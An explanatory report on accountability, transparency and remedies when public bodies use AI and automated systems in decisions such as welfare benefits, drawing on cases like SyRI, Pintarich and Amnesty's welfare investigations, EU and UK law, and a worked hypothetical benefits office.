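# Accountability, transparency and remedies when public bodies delegate decisions to AI systems

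## How public bodies use AI to decide, and what they owe the people affected

Public bodies are the departments, agencies, councils and other organisations that exercise powers given by law. Much of their work is deciding individual cases, such as whether a family keeps its housing benefit, whether a student gets a visa, or how many hours of home care a disabled man receives. Automated decision-making is the use of software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to make all or a substantial part of such a decision. Simpler forms have existed for decades, and newer ones are now common. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), US federal agencies alone have reported 3,611 uses of AI.

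An official who refuses a claim without using AI can usually say what she considered and why it mattered. When an AI system does part of the work, one person may have chosen its aim, another built it and a third signed the decision letter, and perhaps none of them knows enough to answer for the result. The public body still has the same duties to the applicant as it would if an official had made the decision alone.

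### Five degrees of delegation

How much a public body has delegated depends on how much of the decision it leaves to an official. It delegates least when the system only drafts a letter or summarises a long record, and an official reads the result and decides. The UK Home Office, for example, has trialled a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for caseworkers. The caseworker still formally makes the whole decision, but may never learn of a fact that the summary omits.

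A system can also score cases, or flag those that score above a threshold. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to rate a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool as a logistic regression, a formula that weighs facts about the family according to patterns in past child-welfare records. A score doesn't decide a case by itself, but whoever sets the threshold has a large say in which families get a closer look.

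At the third degree, the system recommends an outcome. Several US states wrote their benefit rules into eligibility software, such as Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN, and caseworkers often reviewed samples of the output before it became final. The output was a recommendation in the sampled cases, but is hard to distinguish from a decision in the rest. When these platforms failed, it was usually because someone had coded a rule incorrectly or changed a policy's meaning while translating it into code.

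A decision is fully automated when the system's output takes effect without an official examining the case. This happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used averaged income figures to raise welfare debts against people.

AI agents go further. They carry out a task over many steps, using tools and records, without approval at each step. In a benefits case, an agent might fetch tax records, query an employer, suspend a payment and write to the claimant. Governments have made little use of agents so far. Rystrøm and colleagues give Estonia's Bürokratt as an early example. It began as a chatbot with hand-written rules. Its developers are adding a language model that can query the state's databases, and eventually want it to coordinate the agents of different agencies. It handles citizens' queries but does not rule on their claims. An agent's work has no single moment of decision for an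 official to check, so Rystrøm and colleagues argue that oversight has to shift from judging outputs afterwards to monitoring the system while it runs and interrupting it if necessary.

The degree of delegation has little to do with how a system works inside. Rystrøm and colleagues' typology of systems ranges from hand-coded rules, through "glass-box" models whose learned logic an expert can read and "black-box" models whose logic resists inspection, to general-purpose models, such as large language models, and agents built on them. A few lines of hand-written code can make a decision alone, while a very advanced language model may only produce drafts. Simple code can still be unsafe. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which anyone can read but which may still discriminate against women who took maternity leave.

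A review that coded 91 highly cited papers on AI in government found that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. A finding about a risk score may not hold for a chatbot, so it matters which kind of system a study examined.

### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office handles 100,000 renewals a year. In 2,000 of them, the claimant is no longer entitled, whether through fraud or an honest mistake. The other 98,000 claims are valid. The office buys a system from a supplier, which builds and updates it. The system scores every renewal and flags those that score above a threshold to be stopped.

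Where this purchase sits among the five degrees depends on what the office does after the system flags a case, even if the software and the contract are the same. If an official opens the file and investigates, the system has only scored the case. If she sees the word "stop" and a button to accept it, the system has recommended an outcome. If payments stop automatically overnight, the system has decided alone.

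Because wrong claims are rare, false positives (people flagged who should not have been) can make up a large share of those flagged, even when the system is accurate. Suppose the system caught all 2,000 wrong claims and flagged only one in a hundred of the 98,000 rightful claimants. It would still flag 980 people who were entitled to the money, about a third of everyone flagged. A real system would probably miss some wrong claims, and each miss would increase that share.

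### One refusal letter

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This meaning is narrower than the common use of the word, which is often a loose term for good government, and an outsider can check whether it applies. The actor can be an official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist.

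Suppose the hypothetical office refuses one of its 980 rightful claimants. The refusal letter has the office's name on it but no official's. It gives "a check of your circumstances" as the reason and ends with an address for appeals.

It is hard to identify who should answer for a decision when a manager chose the threshold, the supplier trained the model, and a caseworker may have pressed a key. Rystrøm and colleagues report that scholars still ask whether the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it should be accountable. The software itself cannot be, since it has no duty to explain its output and sanctions would not affect it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) does treat the AI system as the agent whose actions are in question, but in the process it describes, the forum questions a responsible party about the system.

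Even when a forum exists, it may be unable to detect the fault. Appeals go to a tribunal that hears one case at a time, but a bad threshold shows up only across thousands of cases. An auditor could look at all 100,000 renewals, but the letter does not tell the claimant how to reach one. If the claimant does not appeal, no forum learns of the case.

"A check of your circumstances" barely counts as an account, because the claimant learns that something happened but gets no justification for it. Bovens distinguishes an account from the mere supply of information, and holds that the actor must be under a formal or informal obligation to give one. If the model is a black box, the office may be unable to give a better account, because its staff may not know what raised the score.

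Suppose the claimant appeals and the tribunal asks which facts counted against her. The office may be unable to answer because it kept no record of the score or signed a contract that keeps the model's details confidential. Kun observes that writing about accountable AI tends to focus on the request for information and the response, and often omits the debate that should follow. A written statement that nobody can question further also fails Bovens's test.

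Even a diligent tribunal may find that a claimant was entitled without asking whether the system flags people on defensible grounds. Caputo sees a broader drift of this kind in American administrative law, where courts have increasingly used procedure as a proxy for substance. A court can then confirm that a paper trail exists without examining the quality of the reasoning.

Finally, the tribunal restores the benefit, but the threshold stays the same and the next morning's letters are based on it. Scholars disagree about whether accountability needs sanctions. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions is essential, even if the forum never uses them, but prefers the milder word "consequences", because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can be very effective in securing redress. An ombudsman can also apply pressure indirectly, when its report leads parliament to press the minister,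 who then presses the agency. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, and adds a further stage in which the developers update the system. This stage matters for the benefits office because a fine or a resignation would not by itself protect the next rightful claimant, whereas a corrected system might.

### Transparency, reasons and remedy

People often use three other words in place of "accountability". Transparency is public information about which systems a public body uses, what it uses them for, and how well they work. Reasons are the explanation a person receives of why her own case was decided as it was. A remedy is anything that stops, reverses or makes good a wrong, such as a new decision, repayment, compensation or a corrected record.

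A public body can supply any of these without the others. The benefits office could publish its error rate every quarter but still send letters as bare as the one above. It could explain each refusal precisely and allow no appeal. A parliamentary committee could question the director, condemn the scheme and end her career while the claimants go unpaid. Or the office could quietly pay one claimant's arrears after a telephone complaint, providing a remedy without holding anyone accountable.

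Bovens calls openness a prerequisite for accountability, since a forum needs information. He does not consider it a form of accountability, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. Caputo makes a similar distinction about "scrutability", meaning how far outsiders can understand what government does. It covers both whether they can follow the reasons and evidence behind a decision and whether they can identify who is responsible for it. The refusal letter does not help them do either.

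### What makes a remedy effective

Human-rights law sets a higher standard for remedies than most complaints procedures do. Article 2(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, places three duties on each state. It must ensure an effective remedy for anyone whose Covenant rights are violated, even when the violator was acting in an official capacity. It must have a competent authority decide the person's claim, and develop options for going to court. It must also ensure that the authorities enforce the remedies they grant.

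Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone whose Convention rights a state has violated to an effective remedy before a "national authority", which can include bodies other than courts. The registry of the European Court of Human Rights explains the article in its *Guide on Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which does not bind the judges.

Each article protects only the rights in its own treaty, so a claimant who lost her benefit would have to connect the loss to one of those rights, such as privacy or freedom from discrimination. For rights in the Covenant, *General Comment No. 31* (2004) sets out what states must do. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty and issued the comment, calls for accessible remedies that take account of especially vulnerable people, and for independent and impartial bodies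 to investigate complaints promptly and thoroughly. Failing to investigate can itself breach the Covenant.

The Committee treats both ending a continuing violation and making reparation to the individual as essential elements of the right to a remedy. Reparation generally includes appropriate compensation, and can also take the form of restitution, a public apology or a change in law or practice. Some cases call for interim measures while the dispute continues. The state must also act to prevent a recurrence, which goes beyond redress for any single victim. In the benefits office, this could mean continuing payments during an appeal, paying arrears and compensation afterwards, and changing whatever produced the wrong flag. Restoring one claimant's money on appeal after eight months, without changing the threshold, would meet only part of the state's obligation.

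The UN Human Rights Committee acknowledges that violations continue even in countries whose laws provide the right remedies, and presumes that those remedies do not work well in practice. To an outsider, an appeal form is therefore weak evidence that a public body's remedies work. Better evidence would be how many people use the form, how long they wait and what outcome they get.

### The laws and their dates

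Four more recent instruments deal with data or AI directly, and not all of them bind anyone yet.

| Law | Main point for public decisions | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | Restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| UK data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Permits more automated decisions, subject to safeguards | New rules in force since 5 February 2026 |
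| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Commits states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is in use, and to provide remedies | Not in force |
| EU AI Act | Sets duties for the makers and users of "high-risk" systems | In force since 1 August 2024; duties for listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027 |

UK law on automated decisions now differs from EU law. Parliament passed the British act in June 2025, and its main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Organisations may now automate decisions in many circumstances if they put safeguards in place (Pinsent Masons, 2026). The stricter rule still applies to significant decisions based wholly or partly on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity, according to the law firm Littler. That exception could matter a good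 deal to benefits offices, because disability claims contain a lot of medical evidence.

The Framework Convention is an international treaty open to countries outside Europe. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. To take effect, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states, followed by a wait of more than three months. Even if four more ratifications had arrived the next day, it could not take effect before 1 February 2027.

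The parts of the AI Act take effect at different times. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and most of its general provisions since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were also due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because, according to its recitals, technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. For stand-alone systems on the act's list of high-risk uses, the new date is 2 December 2027. That list includes migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

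New high-risk systems have to comply from December 2027. A public body with a system already on the market by then has until August 2030, unless a significant change to the design brings the duties forward. Summaries can mislead on this point. Cooley (2026), for example, lists 2 August 2030 as the new deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, as though it covered all of them, but in the regulation that date appears in the article on older systems.

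Cuatrecasas reads the grace period as depending on when the supplier first lawfully marketed that type and model, so later copies of an unchanged design share it. On that reading, if the invented office were in the EU, it could buy an older model in 2028 and still have until 2030 to meet duties that would apply to a newer product at once. Before signing, its officials would need to ask the supplier when the model first went on sale and what design changes are planned.

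## Deciding whether a decision may be handed to an AI system

A public body has only the powers that the law gives it. Before the benefits office buys its scoring system, its officials need to check whether any statute lets software make the decision, and whether the system would breach claimants' human rights, which can happen even when a statute permits its use. It makes sense to check for legal authority first, because that is usually quicker and the office must change its plan or ask for a new law if it lacks that authority.

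### Whether the law allows it

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An official has discretion when the law lets her choose between outcomes, such as waiving a debt or collecting it. She has a margin of assessment when the law sets a vague condition, such as "suitable for the post", and leaves her to judge whether someone meets it. Calculating a fee from a fixed table involves neither.

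Section 35a does not cover systems that only recommend an outcome, even if the official accepts every recommendation. It also does not cover social benefits, which have their own procedural code. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code lets a benefits authority fully automate a decision as long as nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic procedure would miss. A German version of the benefits office would therefore have more freedom than section 35a would give it, but it would need a way to notice when a claimant writes in to say that her income figure is wrong.

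In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council upheld a data protection law that let public bodies take individual decisions by algorithm alone, because the law set conditions on the software as well as the decision. The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the public body must explain the algorithm's main features to any affected person who asks. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. When someone appeals to the administration, the new decision may not rest solely on the algorithm either. The law also barred the use of sensitive data, such as health information, in these decisions, which would exclude many disability claims.

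The Council also concluded that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for a decision if it can revise its own rules without the public body's control and validation. The body has to control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm handled her case. A machine-learning model that the supplier trained once might still be allowed if staff can explain it and it stays fixed until the body has tested and approved a new version. A model that the supplier retrains every night without the body's approval would not meet the requirement for control.

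Australian judges have had to consider whether a computer's output is a decision at all. The tax office sent a letter to a Mr Pintarich, who owed tax and interest, saying it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. He paid, but the office later pursued him for more interest. The official responsible had entered some details into a template system, which generated the letter, and had not checked the text before it went out.

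In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had never concluded that he should waive the interest, so the letter was not a decision to waive it. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to take account of how technology had changed decision-making, and that letting officials disown what they had sent out in the form of a decision would undermine administrative law.

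The letter in *Pintarich* favoured the citizen, but the majority's reasoning could also apply to refusals. Australia's main statute on judicial review, in which a court examines whether a decision was lawful, applies mainly to "decisions". If a computer stopped a claimant's payments overnight, she might have no decision to challenge under that statute.

Australia's drafters now try to settle the point in legislation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, last updated in March 2026, advises departments that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. The statute must also nominate someone, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. It typically treats the system's decision as that person's own, so it no longer matters that nobody went through a mental process. The nominee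 is usually a minister or the head of an agency. The note is a little inconsistent, since it requires the nominee to be a natural person but also allows a separate legal entity.

Unlike section 35a, the Australian approach does not forbid automating judgement. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel asks departments to get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating judgements such as whether a person is "fit and proper" or has made reasonable efforts. Senate committees will also consider whether the system might apply fixed criteria inflexibly to decisions that should depend on the merits of each case. The Office's note is a starting point for officials who instruct drafters and has no legal force, but a department that ignores it risks a single court ruling that thousands of decisions had no legal basis.

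Even a rule that leaves no discretion can go wrong when someone turns it into code. The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites *Johnson*, a British case about Universal Credit, a monthly benefit that falls as earnings rise. The system assigned wages to months by the date of payment. If a payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, a worker could appear to have earned two salaries in one month and nothing in the next. The government conceded that the method was "arbitrary" but argued that redesigning the system would be too onerous. The judges rejected this defence and held the result irrational because it conflicted with the aims of the benefit's regulations.

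The invented benefits office has a more basic difficulty, because its system does not assess entitlement. The statute presumably lets the office stop payments when a claimant is no longer entitled, for example because her income is too high or she has moved away. The system measures how closely her file resembles those of people who turned out not to be entitled. A close resemblance may be a good reason to look at her case, but it is not a ground for stopping her money. The French Council upheld algorithmic decisions partly because public bodies would still apply the law in force. If the office stops payments overnight on the score alone, it applies a rule that no legislature has passed. If an official investigates each flagged file and decides it on the statutory grounds, the office probably has the authority it needs.

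### What the human-rights reports ask for

A statute can permit an AI system that human-rights law forbids, and since May 2025 three international bodies have published advice on the limits that human-rights law sets. The earliest is *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council. It draws on more than 75 written submissions from states, companies, academics and campaigners. It recommends that states prohibit any AI system that cannot comply with international human-rights standards, and names real-time remote facial recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring as uses to ban.

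For welfare, which is not on that list, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights asks for specific limits and safeguards, as it does for justice, migration and other high-risk areas. One reason for caution is that people can stop dealing with a company whose AI they dislike, but usually can't do the same with a public service. The Working Group mentions a Nigerian register for emergency cash payments during the COVID-19 pandemic, whose automated benchmarks, such as owning a mobile phone and having a bank account, may have excluded some of the people who most needed the money. The Working Group also thinks that some automated decisions are undesirable even with human oversight, but it does not offer a test for identifying them.

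The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights went further on welfare in a report published on 18 June 2026. According to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's summary, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report says that where states cannot effectively mitigate the risks, they should refrain from or prohibit deploying AI in high-risk contexts, including welfare administration, law enforcement, border management and military applications. Without the condition about mitigation, the recommendation would amount to a ban on AI in welfare, which the High Commissioner does not propose.

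The legal argument for this relies on due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. According to García Salamanca, in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the High Commissioner treats it as an existing state obligation that courts developed in other fields, above all environmental law. Researchers have already documented biased and mistaken automated decisions, so a government cannot credibly claim ignorance. The High Commissioner adds the precautionary principle, under which a state may have to hold back when it cannot adequately assess a serious risk. García Salamanca reads this as shifting the burden of proof, so that the state must show a system is safe before anyone has to show it did harm.

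On that approach, not knowing a system's risks counts against deploying it. If the supplier refused to let the benefits office test how often the model wrongly flags disabled claimants, an office following the High Commissioner would treat the refusal as a reason not to buy, rather than record the risk as "unknown" and carry on. It would also have to keep checking the system after launch. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, a summary of the advance version of the report, stresses that the checks should continue from design and training data through to use and remedies. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* adds that the High Commissioner's office wants independent audits and real-world monitoring, with affected communities taking part.

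The Council of Europe's handbook is more cautious because it is meant to help officials apply existing European standards. It starts from the European Court of Human Rights' general practice of respecting governments' choices in social and economic policy unless these are "manifestly without reasonable foundation". Governments have considerably less latitude when they treat people differently because of race, sex, nationality or disability, which requires "very weighty reasons". For example, a government has wide freedom to decide how closely to check for benefit fraud, but much less freedom to check foreigners more closely than citizens.

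The handbook also notes that the Court has shifted the burden of proof to the authorities when the relevant facts lie largely within their exclusive knowledge, which would arguably be the case with AI. A benefits office that cannot inspect its own model could then have to prove that the model does not discriminate. That seems a strong practical reason not to buy a system that the supplier won't let the office inspect.

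None of these documents is binding. The Working Group and the High Commissioner make recommendations. García Salamanca notes that the High Commissioner's report closes by inviting states to use the UN's advisory services and proposes no binding mechanism for compliance. The handbook is guidance that a steering committee adopted in November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *intelligence artificielle* page. By its own account, it does not predict how any future case will end.

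The treaties behind the reports do bind the states that have ratified them. A claimant could not sue the office for disregarding the High Commissioner, but her lawyer could cite the report as evidence that the government should have known about a risk. It is uncertain how much weight a judge would give the report, especially if the government disputes that due diligence already requires so much.

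### The SyRI judgment

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague applied the binding law to SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a welfare system that let Dutch public bodies pool personal data to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. The legislation listed 17 categories of data, including employment, debts, housing, education and benefits. A risk model searched the combined files and produced reports on people who might be worth investigating. Civil-society groups, a trade union federation and two individuals sued the state. According to the Council of Europe, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty also submitted a brief about the system's discriminatory and stigmatising effect.

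The court found that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and permits interference only if it is necessary and proportionate. SyRI was based on a statute, so it had legal authority in the narrow sense. The court also accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that a state may use new technology to do it. But it held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between the fight against fraud and the intrusion into people's lives.

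The court gave heavy weight to secrecy in reaching that conclusion. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, partly because it feared that people would adapt their behaviour, so the judges could not verify how the model worked. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which created a risk of bias against poorer people and migrants, and the judges could not check whether anyone had neutralised that risk. The state also did not automatically tell people that the system had processed their data. The court held that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

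In SyRI, the court found that the law gave nobody outside the government a way to check the system, and that the intrusion was too great without one. It did not decide that fraud algorithms discriminate or that states may not use them, although people sometimes cite the ruling for these claims. A first-instance judgment from one country does not bind courts elsewhere, but the Convention applies across the Council of Europe's member states, so courts in those states could adopt the reasoning. The benefits office might reasonably keep its threshold from the public so that fraudsters cannot work around it, but it would be much harder to justify keeping the model from a judge or an independent auditor.

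### Going through an impact assessment

An impact assessment is a document, written before a system is used, that examines whom the system may harm and how the public body will prevent that harm. From December 2027, Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies to carry one out for most kinds of new high-risk system. Canada's federal government has had its own version since 2019, under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making.

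| | EU AI Act, Article 27 | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Written answers on six subjects | Questionnaire of about 100 questions on risks and safeguards |
| Result | No score | A score that places the system at one of four impact levels |
| Who receives it | A market surveillance authority; a summary goes into an EU database | The public, since the department must publish it |
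| What follows | No result forbids use | Duties grow with the level; at the top two levels a person must make the final decision |

The six subjects in Article 27 are in a reasonable order for the benefits office to follow, even if it is outside the EU. Its officials first describe the process in which they will use the system. They write down whether a flag leads to an investigation, a recommendation or an overnight stop to benefits, because a vague phrase such as "supports decision-making" would hide this.

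They next state how long and how often they will use the system. It scores every renewal once a year. If it wrongly flags one in a hundred rightful claimants each year, at random, someone who claims for ten years has nearly a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. But the errors probably won't be random. The facts that raised someone's score this year, such as an irregular income or a shared address, are likely to still apply next year, so the same people may be flagged repeatedly.

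The third subject is who will be affected. A stopped payment affects the claimant, but also their children and perhaps a landlord. The office should list the groups that might fare worse than average, including disabled people, migrants and people who struggle with online forms.

The officials then have to set out the specific harms to each group in numbers. The office has 98,000 rightful claimants, of whom the system flags 980, or 1%. Suppose that 19,600 of the rightful claimants are disabled and that 490 of these are wrongly flagged. Their false-positive rate is 2.5%. For the other 78,400 it is about 0.6%, so a disabled claimant is four times as likely to lose money she is owed. A supplier could truthfully quote the overall rate of 1% without revealing this difference.

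The fifth subject is human oversight. The system flags 2,980 files a year: the 2,000 wrong claims and 980 rightful ones. If an official needs an hour to review each file, the work would take fewer than two full-time staff. That is a small burden compared with stopping 980 households' payments by mistake, so the overnight stop is hard to defend as necessary. The choice would be harder for an office that flagged ten times as many files.

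Finally, the office describes what it will do if the harms occur, including who is in charge and how people can complain. A useful answer would name the official who can switch the system off and the figures at which she would do so. Article 27 also requires the office to update the assessment when any of these details change. The office may reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, including one by the supplier. This saves effort, but the supplier's assessment could be too optimistic.

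Canada's questionnaire covers many of the same topics, including whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable and whether the effects are reversible. Its advantage is that the answers determine which requirements apply. A system that scores above 50% of the possible risk points is placed at level III, where a person must make the final decision and the head of the department must approve the system. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement.

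The scoring also includes a separate group of questions about safeguards, such as consultation, data quality checks and appeal procedures. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for these deducts 15% from its risk score. Suppose the benefits office had a risk score of 55%. The deduction would move it from level III to level II, and a person would no longer need to make the final decision. The safeguards may well be good, but the deduction depends mainly on whether they exist, not on a measured fall in wrongful refusals.

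Public bodies that want a more open-ended method can use HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe designed for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In February 2026, Council of Europe governments approved supporting materials that help users gather information about a system's context, design and deployment before judging the risks (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Model*, 2026). These materials could help with the third and fourth subjects above, where officials are most likely to overlook a group they never meet.

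### What Amnesty found in three welfare systems

Outsiders have sometimes done this work after a system was running. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examined Denmark's welfare payments agency, Udbetaling Danmark, which used up to 60 algorithmic models to flag possible fraud. Researchers interviewed people affected and studied redacted documents that the authorities had released. One model was designed to identify claimants who had falsely declared themselves single. Another, "Model Abroad", was used to find people with strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area, so that the agency could prioritise them for investigation. Amnesty concluded that the system risked discriminating against migrants and people with unusual living arrangements, and that it might amount to the social scoring that the AI Act bans.

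The Danish agency rejected the comparison with social scoring. It also argued that using citizenship in its models did not count as processing sensitive personal data. Amnesty replied that citizenship can reveal a person's ethnicity and migration status. The agency and its partner ATP, which administers the payments, refused a joint audit with full access to code and data, so Amnesty had little evidence about the models' error rates, though it had good evidence about their design. Its finding on "Model Abroad" does not depend much on error rates, because a model that singles people out for their foreign ties needs a strong justification even if it is accurate.

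The Swedish evidence on outcomes is stronger. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* investigated the Swedish Social Insurance Agency in 2024, and Amnesty reviewed their methods and analysis. The journalists obtained data on the results of fraud investigations, including the characteristics of the people the algorithm had flagged, and applied six standard statistical tests of fairness. They found that the algorithm disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without university degrees.

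The Swedish agency declined to disclose how the model worked and maintained that its use was lawful. Sweden's social insurance inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the algorithm, as then designed, did not treat people equally, and the agency had called that analysis flawed. In 2020 a data protection officer who had worked at the agency warned that it had no legal basis for profiling people in this way. The agency suspended the model in 2025, after Sweden's data protection authority took up the matter.

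Serbia's system is much simpler. Its Social Card registry, in use since March 2022, combines data on income, property and households from other government databases, and alerts social workers when the data do not match a claimant's file. For *Trapped by Automation* (2023), Amnesty interviewed people who had lost their social assistance and found that the registry relied on inaccurate or misleading records. Some people who collected scrap for a living lost support because of how the registry recorded their sales. One woman lost hers after the registry treated donations for her daughter's funeral as income. Amnesty argued that Roma and disabled people were especially at risk.

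The Serbian government presents the registry as an aid to social workers, who still make the decisions. Amnesty answered that overstretched staff had little time to question an alert. The number of people receiving assistance fell after the launch, but some may no longer have qualified, so the fall alone cannot show how many wrongly lost support. The interviews show how the errors happened and how they affected people, but not how common they were. A small trial would have been enough to find some of the errors, because a social worker who opened the funeral case would have seen at once what the money was for.

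### Whether assessments become box-ticking

Critics argue that impact assessments turn into paperwork. The team that wants the system usually fills in the form, often with information from the company that wants to sell it. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights partly supports this criticism. It found that procurement staff have little time or space to examine suppliers' claims critically, and that attention tends to go to the benefits of AI. It also objects that there are no clearly defined red lines even after a public body completes the AI Act's assessment. The act bans a few practices outright, but for everything else a public body can describe a serious harm, list a measure against it and go ahead.

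In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells attributes the difficulty to a lack of state capacity. He argues that the state cannot regulate public-sector AI effectively without enough capacity, because that regulation depends on procurement. On this view, a better form would not help an office where nobody can judge whether a supplier's accuracy figure is meaningful. The benefits office needs at least one person who would think to ask for the false-positive rate among disabled claimants.

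Some failures had causes other than a lack of expertise. In Sweden, the inspectorate identified unequal treatment six years before the journalists did. In the Netherlands, the Council of State, which advises on draft legislation, remarked in 2014 that it was hard to think of any personal data that the SyRI rules would exclude. Both bodies reported the problem, but neither could stop the system, and the governments carried on. These cases suggest that an assessment can identify harm and still achieve very little if nobody who reads it has the power to reject the system.

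Canada's levels partly address this, because a high score gives the department duties it would not otherwise have, but the department scores itself. The High Commissioner deals with this problem by recommending that assessments be independent and, as CADE reports, published. It is harder to say whether such measures reduce wrongful decisions. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights observes that most analysis of harm from governments' use of AI has come after the harm, so there is little experience of early assessments to learn from.

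To keep enthusiasm for the system from swaying its decision, the benefits office could write down, before it sees any test results, what would make it reject the system. It might decide not to let the system stop payments if any group's false-positive rate is more than twice the average. It could also give the final decision to someone outside the team that is buying the system. In the example above, the rule would prevent the system from stopping payments because the rate for disabled claimants is 2.5%, against an average of 1%.

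When a group is small, such a rule could lead the office to reject a fair system by chance. Among 200 rightful claimants from one minority, a fair system with a 1% error rate would wrongly flag two people on average, but about one time in twenty it would flag five or more and be rejected. With dozens of small groups, this would be almost certain to happen for at least one of them. The office could require a larger sample before applying the rule, or repeat the test on a second year's files.

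## Setting the system's goal and keeping control of it

A system can pass a fairness test and still have the wrong goal. Someone has to choose what it predicts, which past cases it learns from and how high a score puts a claimant's payments at risk. Caseworkers used to settle many of these questions case by case. Rystrøm and colleagues draw on an older idea from digital government research, that software moves discretion from "street-level" officials into the design of the system. The designers may work for the benefits office or its supplier, and perhaps nobody has told them they are exercising public power.

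### When the target replaces the legal test

A system's target is the quantity it predicts or maximises. The legal test is whether a claimant is entitled to the money, but no database records this for every past claimant. The supplier therefore needs a substitute that the files do contain, such as whether an official stopped the claim. A model that learns from this predicts which claims officials would stop. Its predictions will depart from the legal test wherever an official made a mistake, or a claimant lost her money because she didn't answer a letter.

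A model used by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) shows how this happens. People who claim Universal Credit can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021, DWP has used machine learning to score these requests and refer the riskiest to staff, who approve or refuse them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool, describes its output as the probability that a request is fraudulent. A separate fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if staff then refused to pay. A refusal for an innocent reason, such as a missing document, would presumably count as a fraud that the model found.

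The department keeps staff from seeing the risk score or knowing that the model picked the request, so they are not just repeating the model's assessment. But the department can only report how often staff refused the requests that the model referred, and this doesn't show how many of the people they refused were committing fraud.

The French family benefits fund, CNAF, scores households by how likely it is to have overpaid them and uses the scores to choose which to inspect. Overpayments can occur without the intent that fraud requires. They are more likely when a benefit depends on frequent declarations of income, as France's minimum-income benefit does. Even a model that predicts overpayments accurately will therefore tend to select poor households for inspection, whether or not they are less honest than others. In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including the digital-rights group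 La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to stop the scoring, arguing that it discriminates and breaches data protection law.

### Learning from past enforcement

Even when the target is well chosen, the training data can reflect where past inspectors looked most. Suppose the benefits office serves two districts with 10,000 claimants each, and 2% of the claims in both are wrong. Last year inspectors checked 2,000 claims in the northern district and 500 in the southern one, and found 40 and 10 wrong claims. If the supplier treats every unchecked claim as correct, the error rate in its training data will be 0.4% in the north and 0.1% in the south. The model will score northern claimants as riskier, inspectors will visit them more often, and next year's data will seem to confirm the scores.

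Training on the checked claims alone would solve the problem in this example, since 40 out of 2,000 and 10 out of 500 are both 2%. But inspectors rarely choose whom to check at random, so the checked claims may not resemble the rest. After a few years, the office could no longer tell whether a group has high scores because its members make more wrong claims or because officials have checked them more.

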